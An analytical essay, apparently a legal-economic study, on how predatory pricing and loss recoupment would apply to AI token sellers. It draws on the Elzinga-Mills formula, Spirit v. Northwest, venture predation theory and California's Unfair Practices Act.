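Even if a seller's rivals left and stayed out, its later profits would have to repay its earlier losses with interest. The economists Kenneth Elzinga and David Mills set out the calculation in a 1989 article, which the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Brooke Group* as "one possible model". In their model, the seller has to earn more from predation than it would have earned by investing the same money elsewhere.

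### The recoupment formula

Elzinga showed the formula at a government hearing in 2006, on slides titled *Predatory Pricing*. If the sacrifice and the gain are the same every month, predation pays when:

S/(1+i) + S/(1+i)^2 + … + S/(1+i)^P < G/(1+i)^(P+1) + … + G/(1+i)^(P+R)

- S is the monthly sacrifice, the profit the firm gives up by charging the predatory price.
- G is the monthly gain, the extra profit the firm earns once the rival has gone.
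- P is the number of months of low prices.
- R is the number of months of high prices before competition returns.
- i is the monthly hurdle rate, the return the firm requires before it will put money into a project.

Dividing by (1+i)^k converts a dollar in month k into its value at the start. The smallest monthly gain that repays the investment is therefore S × ((1+i)^P − 1) / (1 − (1+i)^−R).

A predator wants the predation period, P, to be short and the recoupment period, R, to be long, so it needs rivals that leave quickly and newcomers that arrive slowly. Elzinga (2006) explained in *Kenneth G. Elzinga Remarks* that few markets offer both. If firms can leave easily, others can usually enter easily once the price rises. Exit tends to be slow where entry is hard, for example because a firm that has paid for a specialized factory will keep running it as long as the price covers its running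 costs. Elzinga said that for most alleged cases it is "difficult to come up with examples where recoupment is mathematically possible". He had been an expert for the defendants in *Matsushita* and *Brooke Group*, but in Spirit's case against Northwest he worked for the plaintiff and concluded that the predation was real.

### Northwest's fares at Detroit

Spirit Airlines, a small low-fare carrier, began flying from Detroit to Philadelphia in December 1995 and to Boston in April 1996. Northwest Airlines, which carried 78% of Detroit's passengers, matched or undercut Spirit's fares on both routes, as the Sixth Circuit recounted in *Spirit Airlines, Inc. v. Northwest Airlines, Inc.* (2005).

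| Northwest's lowest one-way fares | Detroit–Boston | Detroit–Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Before its price cut, unrestricted | $411 | $355 |
| Before its price cut, restricted | $189 | $125 |
| While competing with Spirit | $69 | $49 |
| Soon after Spirit left, unrestricted | $271 | $279 |
| Later, unrestricted | $461 | $416 |

Northwest also added seats. It had planned to cut its Boston capacity by about 14% that summer, but instead increased daily round trips from 8.5 to 10.5. On the Philadelphia route it added a 289-seat plane with three times Spirit's daily capacity. Spirit filled no more than 31% of its Boston seats in any month, and it left both routes in September 1996. Northwest then reduced its flights and raised its fares.

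Spirit could leave quickly because an airline can move its planes to other routes, but it could not return as easily. Northwest had long leases on 64 of the airport's 86 gates. Spirit had spent $100,000 to add the Philadelphia flight and paid landing fees 25% higher than airlines with leases did. A Northwest memorandum recommended demolishing the old concourses when the city built a new terminal, so that competitors could not use the gates Northwest gave up. The next significant entrant on the Philadelphia route, Pro Air, arrived 19 months after Spirit left and flew from a different Detroit airport.

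Mills applied the formula to Philadelphia, where the low fares lasted about three months. In one of his estimates, Northwest gave up $241,126 a month while Spirit was there and gained between $570,769 and $756,845 a month after it left. The total sacrifice was about $723,000, which one or two months of higher fares would repay at a hurdle rate of 15% a year.

The result depends on the benchmark, which is the fare Northwest would have charged if it had accepted Spirit as a lasting competitor. A higher benchmark increases the estimated sacrifice and reduces the estimated later gain. When Mills based the benchmark on comparable routes instead of costs, recovery took two to seven months, depending on how long Northwest expected the fight to last and how strongly passengers responded to fares. That was still well within the 19 months before Pro Air arrived.

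The old $355 fare would have been the wrong benchmark. Kaplow (2017), in *Recoupment and Predatory Pricing Analysis*, notes that a dominant firm's price before a rival arrives is the monopoly price, so measuring from it can greatly overstate the sacrifice. The same problem would arise if a token seller with little competition cut its price when a competitor released a new model. A court would have to estimate what the seller would have charged if the new competitor had stayed in the market.

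### Why the Sixth Circuit sent the case to trial

The trial court ruled for Northwest without a trial because Northwest made money on each route as a whole. Spirit's experts looked only at the price-sensitive passengers for whom the two airlines competed, mainly leisure travellers. They counted anyone who paid less than $225 as price-sensitive. On the Boston route, those passengers brought in an average of $64.82 each, which was $8.07 less than Northwest's average variable cost. On the Philadelphia route, the shortfall was $6.53.

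Judge Moore, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, gave an example of how both sides could be right about the numbers. A flight costs $1,000 to operate plus $10 for each passenger. It carries 20 people, so its average variable cost is $60 per passenger. Ten pay $120 and ten pay $50. The flight makes a profit of $500, but the cheap seats sell for $10 less than average variable cost.

The appeals court held that a jury should decide whether those cheap seats could be a separate market. Much of the evidence came from Northwest. Its manager for domestic pricing testified that he viewed business and leisure travel as separate markets, and experts it had hired for its own predatory pricing suit against American Airlines had drawn the same distinction. A coding company that sued over a flat subscription plan would want similar evidence that the seller treated programmers as a separate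 group.

Northwest's expert, Janusz Ordover, also disputed the recoupment analysis. He rejected Mills's assumptions about what fares Northwest would otherwise have charged, denied that Northwest expected to drive Spirit out by matching its fares, and thought another airline could have entered at Detroit. The Sixth Circuit found both sides' experts credible enough for a jury to believe, and reversed the lower court's ruling in Northwest's favor because a judge may not choose between them before trial.

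The majority also said that even if Northwest's prices were above average variable cost, the jury would still have to consider whether the low fares and added capacity had injured competition. Elzinga called this a surprise. It fits poorly with *Brooke Group*, which treats prices above the relevant cost as lawful, so a plaintiff challenging token prices would be unwise to depend on it. The case is a better precedent on recoupment, because Spirit's experts could point to a short price war, a clear rise in fares and a physical bottleneck that explained why competitors stayed away.

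### The sum for a token seller

Suppose, with invented numbers, that tokens cost $2.00 per million to supply, including a normal profit, and that competition keeps the price at that level. A seller cuts its price to $1.60 and sells 1,000 trillion tokens a month, so it loses $400 million a month. Its rivals give up after 24 months. The seller's hurdle rate is 1.5% a month, or nearly 20% a year.

The losses add up to $9.6 billion. Discounted to the start, they are worth about $8.0 billion. By the end of the 24th month, they have grown with interest to about $11.5 billion, and the later profits have to repay that amount. If costs and sales stay constant, the required increase above $2.00 depends on how long the seller can keep its price up:

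| Months of high prices | Extra profit needed each month | Increase per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $2.01 billion | $2.01 |
| 12 | $1.05 billion | $1.05 |
| 24 | $572 million | 57 cents |
| 36 | $414 million | 41 cents |
| 60 | $291 million | 29 cents |

A seller with three years to recover its losses would need to charge about 21% more than the competitive price, and one with a single year would need to charge over 50% more. An increase of 40 cents, equal to the earlier discount, would take about 38 months to recover 24 months of losses. An increase of less than 17 cents would never recover them, because it would not cover the interest.

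Courts sometimes assume that recovering losses must take at least as long as incurring them. In *Matsushita*, the Supreme Court thought that companies accused of 20 years of losses could need a similar period to recover. Leslie objects in *Predatory Pricing and Recoupment* (2013) that the later margin may be much larger than the earlier loss. In his example, Northwest matched a competitor's $69 fare between Minneapolis and Detroit, then charged $467 after the competitor left. The table supports his objection, since a seller that could add $1.05 would recover two years of losses in one.

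He also accuses courts of setting a trap for plaintiffs. A court may say that the low prices were too brief to drive anyone out, or that they lasted so long that the seller could never recover its losses. The formula avoids this problem by including the length of the losses and the size and length of the later gains, but the plaintiff has to supply evidence for each.

A smaller price increase may also last longer, because a seller can keep its price just below the level at which a newcomer could make money, a practice called limit pricing. Adding 41 cents for three years might therefore be easier than adding $1.05 for one. Entry may also be slow even when it looks easy. Leslie describes a 1995 case in which the Third Circuit reasoned that high prices for distributing advertising circulars would attract many newcomers, although a company called Advo had charged a monopoly price for years before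 anyone entered.

### What falling costs do to the sum

The table assumes that the cost of a token never changes. If the competitive price instead fell 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for a given level of performance, a price of $2.00 would drop to about 1.2 cents after two years. Adding 41 cents would then bring the price to about 43 cents, 36 times the competitive level. Customers would have a strong reason to look for another supplier, and a newcomer could charge a tenth as much and still make a large profit.

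Buyers might not notice the overcharge at first, because they would see the price fall 73%, from $1.60 to 43 cents. The plaintiff would have to show what the price would have been under competition, perhaps by using the prices that independent hosts charge for an open-weight model of the same age. A seller could therefore, in principle, recoup its losses while prices fall, but an overcharge this large would be hard to hide from an expert and even harder to sustain.

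The comparison is somewhat unfair to the plaintiff, because costs falling that fast would also reduce the losses. A seller that left its price at $1.60 would cover its costs again in just over a month. After about eight months, it would lose less than 40 cents per million tokens even if it gave them away. To stay below cost for two years, it would have to keep cutting its price.

If the seller always charges 20% less than cost and still sells 1,000 trillion tokens a month, its losses, valued at the start, are only $1.9 billion. To recover them over the following 36 months, it has to charge about 10 cents per million tokens instead of 41. That is still more than eight times the competitive price. The seller loses most of the money early, when each token is expensive, and has to earn it back when the whole market for those tokens is worth far less.

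### Growing use and newer models

Revenue can rise even as prices fall. By March 2026, companies' total spending on AI had risen even though tokens had become cheaper, according to Ramp data reported in Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026). If the seller has to earn $414 million a month and its sales have grown from 1,000 trillion to 10,000 trillion tokens a month, it needs to earn only about 4 cents per million tokens.

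The 4-cent figure assumes that sales grow after the period of losses ends. If sales instead grow steadily to ten times their starting level during those 24 months, and the seller still loses 40 cents per million tokens, its losses rise from $8.0 billion to about $28 billion. Recovering them over 36 months would take about 14 cents per million. That is less than 41 cents, but the seller must risk more than three times as much money.

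If use grows as fast as the price falls, monthly revenue at the competitive price stays at $2 billion. Recovering the losses from a 20% discount for two years then requires a price increase of about 21% for three years, the same as when price and use stay constant. Use would have to double about every 3.2 months to offset a 13-fold annual fall in price. OpenRouter's traffic grew faster than that, but it may not be typical of the market. A court should therefore forecast the seller's revenue at competitive prices, because a forecast of the price per token alone could wrongly make recoupment look impossible.

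A move to newer models has a similar effect. Suppose that after two years the seller's customers have switched to a better model whose competitive price is again $2.00. The required 41 cents is then an increase of 21%, as before. Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, found that the prices of leading models fell and then rose again over three years, which suggests that sellers can sometimes charge more for a new generation. The higher prices may still not have exceeded the competitive level, since newer models may cost more to run.

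A given price increase is also less noticeable on an expensive model. If output tokens made up a tenth of a seller's total and the seller raised only their price, an average increase of 41 cents per million across all tokens would mean charging about $4.14 more per million output tokens. That would nearly double the price of the cheapest model on PitchBook's July 2026 list, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, but add only 8% to the price of the most expensive, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

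But the seller would need market power over the new model. Driving rivals out of the market for today's models would not help it two years later if those rivals or others had released good replacements. The plaintiff would have to show that the low prices had stopped rivals from developing those replacements. Roytburg reported in September 2026 that buyers were starting to treat tokens as a commodity, interchangeable like salt or wheat. To the extent that buyers treat a new model this way, its seller would struggle to charge more than the competitive price.

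### When rivals share the gains

The calculation so far includes only the seller's own sales. In an oligopoly, the predator bears the losses alone, but every remaining company earns more when prices rise. Brown & Williamson had 11% to 12% of the cigarette market. The Supreme Court calculated that the industry would have to earn about $9 in profit above the competitive level for each $1 the company invested in predation, because about $8 would go to competitors that had risked nothing. For Brown & Williamson to recover its loss of almost $15 million, the industry would have needed about $130 million of extra profit, before interest.

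For each dollar a predator recovers by charging more than the competitive price, buyers across the market pay an extra $1 divided by the predator's market share. For a token seller with 40% of sales, that is $2.50, of which $1.50 goes to rivals. If that seller needs to recover $414 million a month, buyers have to pay about $1.04 billion a month more than they would under competition.

The price per token does not have to rise by the same multiple. If the seller keeps its 1,000 trillion tokens a month and its rivals sell the other 1,500 trillion, it still needs 41 cents per million. If it became a monopolist and took over all 2,500 trillion, it would need only about 17 cents, because it could spread the recovery over its former rivals' customers as well as its own.

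Sharing the market also gives each rival a reason to undercut the others. A company selling 500 trillion tokens a month would earn about $207 million extra by holding the price 41 cents above cost. If it cut its price by 5 cents and doubled its sales, it would earn about $364 million, at least until the others responded. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was weighing price cuts in anticipation of cuts by Anthropic, which does not support the idea that the two would keep prices high together after a price war.

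The Supreme Court recognized that an oligopoly might make recovery easier because the predator need not bankrupt its target. As in Liggett's theory, the target may instead raise its own price and share in the higher profits. But the Court considered tacit coordination the least likely way to recover predatory losses, and under *Rebel Oil*, a section 2 plaintiff in California could not rely on it.

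### Which inputs decide the result

Changing one assumption at a time shows which assumptions most affect whether the losses could be recovered. The starting point is the constant-cost example, with 24 months of losses and 36 months of recovery.

| Change | Increase needed per million tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 41 cents |
| Rivals leave after 12 months | 19 cents |
| High prices last only 12 months | $1.05 |
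| Hurdle rate is 3% a month | 63 cents |
| Seller loses a fifth of its sales when it raises the price | 52 cents |
| Scheme has only an even chance of working | 83 cents |
| Seller loses 80 cents per million instead of 40 | 83 cents |
| Use grows tenfold after rivals leave | 4 cents |

The length of the high-price period and the growth of the market affect the result most, and they are also the hardest to predict for AI. The time rivals take to leave has the next largest effect. A court could reasonably estimate the hurdle rate from the return the company demands on other investments, and doubling that rate changes the result by only about half.

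A higher estimate of the seller's costs helps a plaintiff prove below-cost pricing, but it also raises the amount the seller must recover. Kaplow warns that plaintiffs who exaggerate a defendant's costs may weaken their case on recoupment. In the example, an expert who put the loss at 80 cents instead of 40 would help prove below-cost pricing and then have to explain how the seller could charge 83 cents more than the competitive price for three years.

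Leslie thinks liability should not depend on this calculation. In his example, a firm makes a product for $10, sells two million units at $9 and then earns $3 million by charging $11. It has recovered its $2 million loss, so it can be liable. If it had charged $8 at first, it would have lost $4 million and escaped liability, although later buyers paid the same high price. His objection is strong for later buyers, who may not have bought anything during the price war. But in the $8 case, buyers as a group saved $4 million and then paid $3 million extra, which is why the Supreme Court sees less reason to intervene.

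A calculation showing that the losses could be recovered does not prove predation because, as Kaplow observes, a seller also has to recover the cost of an introductory offer. A token seller's forecast from before the price cut would be better evidence if it showed the price rising to $2.41 once a named competitor had stopped training new models.

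## Recovering losses through other products, reputation or share sales

The recoupment formula assumes that a seller recovers its losses by charging more for the product it sold below cost. Since the early 1980s, economists have identified other ways predation could be profitable. The seller might cut off a rival's funding, trick it into leaving the market, or scare newcomers away from other markets. It might earn the money back on a second product. If the seller is a start-up, its early investors might profit by selling their shares before anyone knows whether the company can recover its losses.

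John McGee, whose work the Supreme Court relied on when it called predation rare, assumed that a healthy target could borrow enough to survive a price war. In *Predatory Pricing*, Bolton, Brodley and Riordan reply that this assumption often fails because lenders and rivals can't tell whether a low price comes from low costs, weak demand or predation.

### Cutting off a rival's funding

Financial-market predation works because investors often fund a young company in stages and stop if its early results are poor. Investors could protect the company by promising to fund it regardless of its results, but then its managers would have no pressure to perform. They also can't easily promise to overlook poor results only when predation has occurred, because they would have to prove the predation in court.

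Bolton and colleagues would ask a plaintiff who relies on this theory to show five things:

- The target depends on outside money.
- Its investors decide whether to continue by looking at its early results.
- The low prices hurt those results enough to threaten its funding.
- The predator knows that the target depends on investors.
- The predator can pay for the price war itself, or can borrow much more easily than the target.

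Their example is a cable television monopoly in Sacramento, California, in the 1980s. A newcomer with $6 million laid cables past 5,000 homes and hoped to expand across a market of 400,000. The monopolist offered basic service there for as little as $1 a month and gave free colour televisions to customers who had signed up with the newcomer. The newcomer needed to connect 25% to 30% of the homes to break even, but connected only 170, about 3%. It stopped expanding after eight months.

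The monopolist spent about $1 million on this campaign and estimated that keeping the newcomer out saved it $16.5 million a year. At that rate, it recovered the cost in about three weeks by keeping profits it already had. The newcomer's owners were rich and never used their bank credit line, so they may have been unwilling, rather than unable, to continue. But the monopolist wrote in an internal memorandum about sending a message to the newcomer's bankers, which is unusually direct evidence of the strategy. The monopolist settled the case during the trial for $12 million.

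A price war by Google against OpenAI would meet several of the five conditions. OpenAI has had trouble completing its latest funding round, the whole industry knows it needs the money, and Google could cover its own losses with advertising profits. A plaintiff would still have to prove that Google sold tokens below cost and that this deterred investors more than OpenAI's poorly received new model did. OpenAI's investors are also better informed than the theory assumes. Microsoft, a large shareholder, supplies much of OpenAI's computing and sells access to models itself, so it could probably tell a predatory price from an efficient one, though it might still refuse to fund OpenAI through a price war.

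### Pretending to have lower costs

In cost signalling, a seller cuts its price to make a rival believe it has found a cheaper way to produce. Bolton and colleagues imagine two firms that both charge $60. One is working on a breakthrough that would let it charge $40 and take the whole market. The work fails, but the firm charges $40 anyway. The rival suspects a bluff but can't see the other firm's costs.

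A rival may leave even if it thinks the low price is probably a bluff. Suppose a hypothetical rival could earn $5 million in another business. Staying would earn it $20 million if the low price is a bluff, but lose it $30 million if the price reflects a real breakthrough. Leaving is better on average once the chance of a real breakthrough exceeds 30%.

Cost signalling works only if the rival can't check the seller's costs and finds the supposed breakthrough believable. Tokens seem to suit this strategy, because AI companies keep the size of their models secret and serving costs fall quickly. But a developer that believed a competitor had found a cheaper method would probably try to copy it before giving up, perhaps by hiring some of the competitor's engineers. The best proof of cost signalling would be internal records showing that the seller knew its costs had not fallen and set its price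 to make rivals think they had.

### Fighting one newcomer to deter others

A company that sells in many markets can lose money in one to drive out a new competitor and protect its profits in the rest. Potential competitors in the other markets see what happened and stay away. The company gains by keeping its prices in those markets where they are, so it doesn't have to raise them.

If the number of markets is fixed, this faces a logical objection that economists call the chain-store paradox. The company has no reason to fight in the last market, because there is nobody left to deter. Newcomers know this, so a fight in the second-to-last market wouldn't deter anyone either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market. Bolton and colleagues answer that the paradox disappears when there is no definite last market, or when newcomers aren't sure why the company cuts its prices.

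They illustrate the theory with the Bell telephone company in Madison, Wisconsin. Bell had only 236 customers there when a local company entered in the 1890s at half Bell's price. Bell soon cut its rates to a quarter of their original level and kept them low for 13 years. After ten years the local company had 2,500 subscribers to Bell's 900, but it could not raise the money to connect with other regions. It eventually sold out to Bell for less than its shareholders had invested. A group that later planned to compete in Milwaukee found no backers. Bell later earned returns of 10% a year in Milwaukee and 16% in Chicago, while its capital cost between 5% and 6%.

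Low prices were only part of the explanation, because Bell also refused to connect its rivals to its network and pressed banks not to lend to them. The Madison price war lasted so long that Bell may never have recovered its cost in Madison, so the case for predation depends on what Bell gained elsewhere.

Because almost any company could be accused of wanting to look tough, Bolton and colleagues would accept a reputation theory only alongside another theory, such as an attack on a rival's funding. They would also require evidence that the company set out to build the reputation, such as a written plan, publicity about a defeated rival, or repeated price cuts against one newcomer after another. An AI company might create such evidence if it slashed the price of its own competing model every time a new developer released its first one. OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna is far from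 enough evidence, because it is a single event and OpenAI has strong rivals in every market it serves.

### How courts have treated recovery in a second market

The federal government relied on a reputation theory in its case against American Airlines. It said that American lost $41 million by adding seats on four routes from Dallas, and that doing so protected high fares on thirty routes where American had a monopoly. Low-cost airlines could have competed on those routes too if they had built a hub at Dallas. On the government's theory, driving them out removed that threat and discouraged other airlines from entering. American could recover its loss by protecting an average of about $1.4 million in profit on each of the thirty routes, before interest. Its chief executive had cautioned beforehand that there was "no point to diminish profit" unless the low-cost airlines would leave.

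American Airlines argued that a court could consider only the routes with the low fares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for Appellant United States of America* admitted that none of its cited cases squarely approved recovery in another market, but said that no case had squarely rejected it. It also noted that in *Brooke Group* the alleged losses were on generic cigarettes and the alleged gains on branded ones, and that the Supreme Court did not object to that part of the theory.

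American's better argument was that a reputation for predation looks like a reputation for fierce, lawful competition. The government answered that a court must judge the conduct that created the reputation, and can do so by comparing prices with costs. American also warned that any company operating in several markets would have to face trial. The government replied that judges could still end such cases on other grounds. The Tenth Circuit did so, ruling against the government on cost without considering recoupment. The trial court had called the government's estimate of American's gains speculative.

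The Tenth Circuit cited research showing that a company can profit from predation in one market by recovering its losses in others, and said it no longer approached such claims "with the incredulity that once prevailed". In 2005 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to this remark as a sign that theories it considered discredited were returning to the courts. But the remark did not help the government, and it doesn't bind other courts.

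The Third Circuit had been more sceptical in the 1995 case about advertising circulars. It accepted that predation can make sense because of gains in another market, but it rejected the plaintiff's reputation theory, which implied that every market had entry barriers. In a 1984 case against General Foods, the Federal Trade Commission didn't decide whether losses could be recovered in other markets. Procter & Gamble had been testing Folger coffee in a few eastern cities, and General Foods responded by selling Maxwell House there below average variable cost, in Syracuse for seven of nine quarters. Procter & Gamble took eight years to finish expanding across the East, which gave General Foods time to earn the money back in cities where it had never cut its prices. The Commission dismissed the case because it treated the whole country as the market, and General Foods had only 24% of it.

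Hemphill and Weiser argue that *Brooke Group* leaves plaintiffs free to prove recovery in another market. The Supreme Court told judges to study the particular scheme the plaintiff alleges. The scheme it rejected in that case depended on tacit coordination among cigarette makers, and nobody presented the Court with theories about reputation or funding.

They also reject the idea that a deeper price cut makes predation less likely because the seller has more to recover. A deep cut is reasonable evidence that the seller expected to recover its losses, but a court still has to check whether that expectation was realistic, so a plaintiff would need separate evidence from the second market.

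Bolton and colleagues would count higher prices in a linked market as recoupment only if the predator has market power there. American Airlines already carried more than 70% of the passengers at Dallas, but most AI companies have no comparable position in a second market. Even for those that do, Edlin argues that monopolists probably do more harm with above-cost price cuts, which *Brooke Group* protects, than with below-cost ones.

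### What cheap tokens could help to sell

A seller may have an innocent reason to lose money on one product if doing so helps it sell more of another. Suppose a cloud company loses $100 million a month on tokens, but the customers it attracts also rent storage and computing that bring in $120 million a month in extra profit. The company gains $20 million a month even if every rival stays in business. If the extra profit were only $60 million, it would lose $40 million a month, and a court could ask what else it hoped to gain.

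The useful question is therefore whether the plan would have been profitable if the rivals had stayed in the market. Kaplow (2018) criticizes courts for overlooking how much the harm from punishing a low price depends on why the company charged it. Punishing the first cloud company would do a lot of harm, because other companies would stop offering cheap products that make their main products more useful.

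AI companies could use low token prices to support at least five other sources of profit:

| Source | Ordinary profit | Recovery through market power |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Token customers also rent storage and computing at competitive rates | Customers pay more because rival model developers have gone |
| Office software | A good assistant persuades more people to subscribe | The seller keeps a high price because no AI company survives to offer a rival product |
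| Advertising | Advertisers pay market rates to reach more users | Advertisers pay more because there is no other large chatbot |
| Agents' commissions | Shops pay for sales they would not otherwise have made | Shops pay more because they can't reach buyers any other way |
| Usage data | The next model is better or cheaper to run | Rivals can't improve their models without the data, and the seller raises its price |

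Cloud services are a weak basis for a claim. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete for the same customers, and Anthropic sells Claude through all three. If one of these cloud providers drove a model developer out of business, the provider would still have to match the other two's prices for storage and computing.

A small commission could recover large losses. The token seller in the earlier example needed $414 million a month for three years. If its agents arranged $50 billion of purchases a month, an extra commission of about 0.8% would bring in that much. But shops could refuse to deal with an expensive agent, or offer lower prices to people who used a cheaper one. The plaintiff would have to show that one company's agents controlled access to so many buyers that shops couldn't do either.

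The benefits a seller gets from user data are mostly legitimate, since customers gain from a better model. It is less clear whether the seller needed below-cost prices to get the data, because it could have paid testers or built practice tasks for its models instead. A plaintiff would also have to overcome the evidence that developers now improve their models mainly without user data.

The most plausible theory of how an AI company could recover its losses is that cheap tokens protect an existing monopoly. A federal judge has ruled that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in web search, and a chatbot can replace a search engine for many questions. If cheap or free access to Gemini stopped OpenAI from becoming a serious rival in search, Google could keep its current advertising rates, much as the cable company in Sacramento kept its old prices. But Google would want a good chatbot anyway,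 because its users might otherwise leave. The plaintiff would have to show that Google lost more on tokens than it could expect to regain by keeping those users, and that it accepted the loss because it expected OpenAI to fail. The same reasoning would apply to Microsoft if an AI company were developing a rival to its office software. If Microsoft sold tokens and office software together for one price, the separate rules on bundled discounts would also matter.

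### Selling shares before the losses come back

*Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) describes how predatory pricing can be profitable for a start-up's investors and founders even if the company never recovers its losses. Venture capitalists, who invest other people's money in start-ups, fund the below-cost prices. The start-up drives out its rivals and wins a dominant share of the market. The early investors, and often the founders, then sell their shares to buyers who expect monopoly profits.

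The scheme suits venture capital. A fund typically lasts ten years, which leaves five or six years between buying shares in a start-up and selling them. Most of its start-ups fail or grow modestly, so the fund needs one or two that grow enormously, and low prices are a quick way to grow. Private companies also don't have to publish their accounts, so rivals and their lenders may think a company's prices are low because it is efficient, when in fact investors are subsidizing them.

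Uber is the main example of recovering losses through share sales. It raised about $24 billion from private investors and lost $3 billion or more in each of the three years before it went public in 2019. Benchmark, one of its first backers, made about $5.8 billion. Uber did not report an operating profit until 2023, and many investors who bought its shares at the listing lost money.

Wansley and Weinstein argue that later investors may pay a high price for shares even if they anticipate this, because a small chance of owning a company like Google can be worth it. They also accept that start-ups often sell below cost for innocent reasons, such as testing a new product, so they call such pricing predatory only if the company aims it at particular rivals and keeps it up for a long time. Uber, for instance, targeted Lyft by creating fake Lyft accounts to learn its prices and paying bonuses to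 drivers who worked for both companies.

The theory convincingly explains why investors would pay for predation, but the test under *Brooke Group* is whether buyers of the product will be harmed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors spend $1 billion on cheap tokens to give their company a 10% chance of a monopoly worth $40 billion. Later investors might pay $4 billion for that chance, giving the early investors a $3 billion profit. If no monopoly follows, which is the outcome 90% of the time, token buyers have received $1 billion in subsidies and the later investors have lost $4 billion. Under *Brooke Group*, that outcome is good for buyers, regardless of the investors' losses.

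Wansley and Weinstein accept that a failed attempt to dominate a market doesn't harm consumers in a way antitrust law recognizes. They worry more about a company that has driven out its rivals but hasn't yet recovered its losses, and they think Uber is one. Later buyers may then pay too much, and everyone has fewer products to choose from. They also think the money the company lost could have gone to start-ups with useful inventions. These harms are real, but a plaintiff can't satisfy the current test by proving them.

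Wansley and Weinstein would prefer the courts to drop the recoupment requirement. Failing that, they would let a plaintiff meet it by showing that investors believed the company had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses. A jury could infer this belief from the investors' willingness to keep funding an unprofitable company. This approach might still fail in the token example, because the later investors paid $4 billion although they saw only a 10% chance of a monopoly, which a court might not consider a dangerous probability. Wansley and Weinstein also acknowledge that an investor may buy shares only because it expects to find a more optimistic buyer. A high share price is therefore weak evidence that investors expected the company to recover its losses. Documents in which investors discussed what the company would charge after its rivals left would be far better evidence, and a plaintiff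 could use them under the current test.

### Anthropic's share sale and OpenAI's delay

In *AI Has an Uber Problem*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2024) warned that the leading AI companies might be able to satisfy their investors only "by crushing all competition". He based this partly on press reports about Anthropic's margins. But he distinguished between companies that spend investors' money on research and factories, such as Tesla, and those that spend it on subsidies for customers, as Uber did. Anthropic looks more like Tesla in this respect, because in the first half of 2026 it spent much more on computing for research than on serving customers.

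Anthropic's accounts weaken the comparison with Uber further, because its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was well above its total computing costs. Wansley and Weinstein expect venture predation to be most fragile around a stock market listing, when a company has to reveal its costs. WeWork, which rented out shared offices, collapsed soon after it filed its prospectus. Anthropic revealed its costs and still raised more than $100 billion in November. Its new shareholders may have expected monopoly prices, but they may also have expected it to grow at roughly its existing margins.

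Early investors may not have sold any shares yet. When a company issues new shares, the money goes to the company, and existing shareholders usually have to wait 180 days after a listing before they can sell. If Anthropic followed that practice, its early investors could not sell until the spring of 2027.

OpenAI resembles Uber more closely than Anthropic does. Its losses are much larger, and it has kept its detailed accounts private by putting off a listing until 2027. Its early investors can sell shares privately before the listing. Menlo Ventures sold half of its Uber shares this way and made 93 times its investment. But the scheme works only if later investors believe a monopoly is coming, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was struggling to find enough buyers for its new shares.

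When OpenAI publishes a prospectus, a plaintiff should check it for margin forecasts. Before Uber's listing, its executives told investors to expect an adjusted profit margin of 25% once competitive pressures eased. A similar forecast from OpenAI would support a claim only if the forecast depended on weaker competition, because cheaper chips or more efficient models could raise its margins just as much.

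## Other legal routes against low token prices

A competitor that can't prove recoupment under section 2 of the Sherman Act may have a better claim under another law. The table compares the alternatives with the European rule, which doesn't require proof of recoupment.

| Route | Who can bring a case | Price and cost | Must recoupment be likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Unfair Practices Act | Private plaintiffs and public prosecutors | Below full cost, including overhead | No |
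| Bundled discount under section 2 (Ninth Circuit) | Injured businesses and the government | One product below cost after it absorbs the whole discount | No |
| Price squeeze under section 2 | Injured businesses and the government | Retail product below cost | Yes |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | No fixed test | Unsettled |
| California COMPETE Act, from 2027 | Attorney General and district attorneys | No fixed test | Unsettled |
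| European Union, Article 102 | Competition authorities and injured businesses | Below average variable cost, or below average total cost with a plan to eliminate a competitor | No |

### California's Unfair Practices Act

The Unfair Practices Act, which dates from the Great Depression, prohibits selling a product below cost, or giving it away, "for the purpose of injuring competitors or destroying competition". The plaintiff doesn't have to define a market or prove monopoly power. The Act also covers services, so an AI company could not defend itself by arguing that tokens are not goods, as it could under the Robinson-Patman Act. The ban on such giveaways could apply to free chatbots.

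The Act defines cost much more broadly than the federal measures do. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17026* includes raw materials, labour and "all overhead expenses" in a producer's cost. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17029* counts executives' salaries, rent, interest, depreciation and advertising as overhead. In the earlier hypothetical example, serving costs, added capacity and training came to $2.75 per million tokens. If general research, offices and advertising add 75 cents, the cost under the Act is $3.50. A price of $3.00 would then be below cost in California, although it covers even the long-run average incremental cost.

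This definition would help a plaintiff most against OpenAI, whose adjusted expenses in the third quarter of 2026 were about twice its revenue. OpenAI would argue that research on future models is not a cost of today's tokens, and the plaintiff would need a reasonable way to divide the overhead among products. A plaintiff suing Anthropic, which roughly covered its expenses that quarter, would do better to challenge one model or subscription plan than its sales as a whole.

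For distributors, cost means the invoice or replacement cost, whichever is lower, plus the cost of doing business. If nobody proves the cost of doing business, the Act presumes that it is 6%. A company reselling tokens bought for $10 per million would then have to charge at least $10.60 per million.

The plaintiff must also prove the seller's purpose, which the California Supreme Court interpreted in *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999) as a desire to injure competitors. L.A. Cellular sold telephones below cost and made up the losses on its telephone service. Its competitors could not do the same because they sold telephones but could not sell the service. An AI company that gives away a chatbot to attract paying subscribers is in a similar position. Knowing that its rivals will lose business is not enough to make it liable.

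If the plaintiff shows sales below cost and a resulting injury, the court presumes that the seller intended to injure competitors, and the seller has to rebut this. Justia's *CACI No. 3301. Below Cost Sales*, a model jury instruction, also lists a defence for sellers who in good faith meet a competitor's legal price. The California Supreme Court upheld the rejection of this defence in *People v. Pay Less Drug Store* (1944), where some of the below-cost sales began weeks or months after the competitor had stopped offering its low price. A company that cut token prices because it expected a rival to do so would have a similar timing problem.

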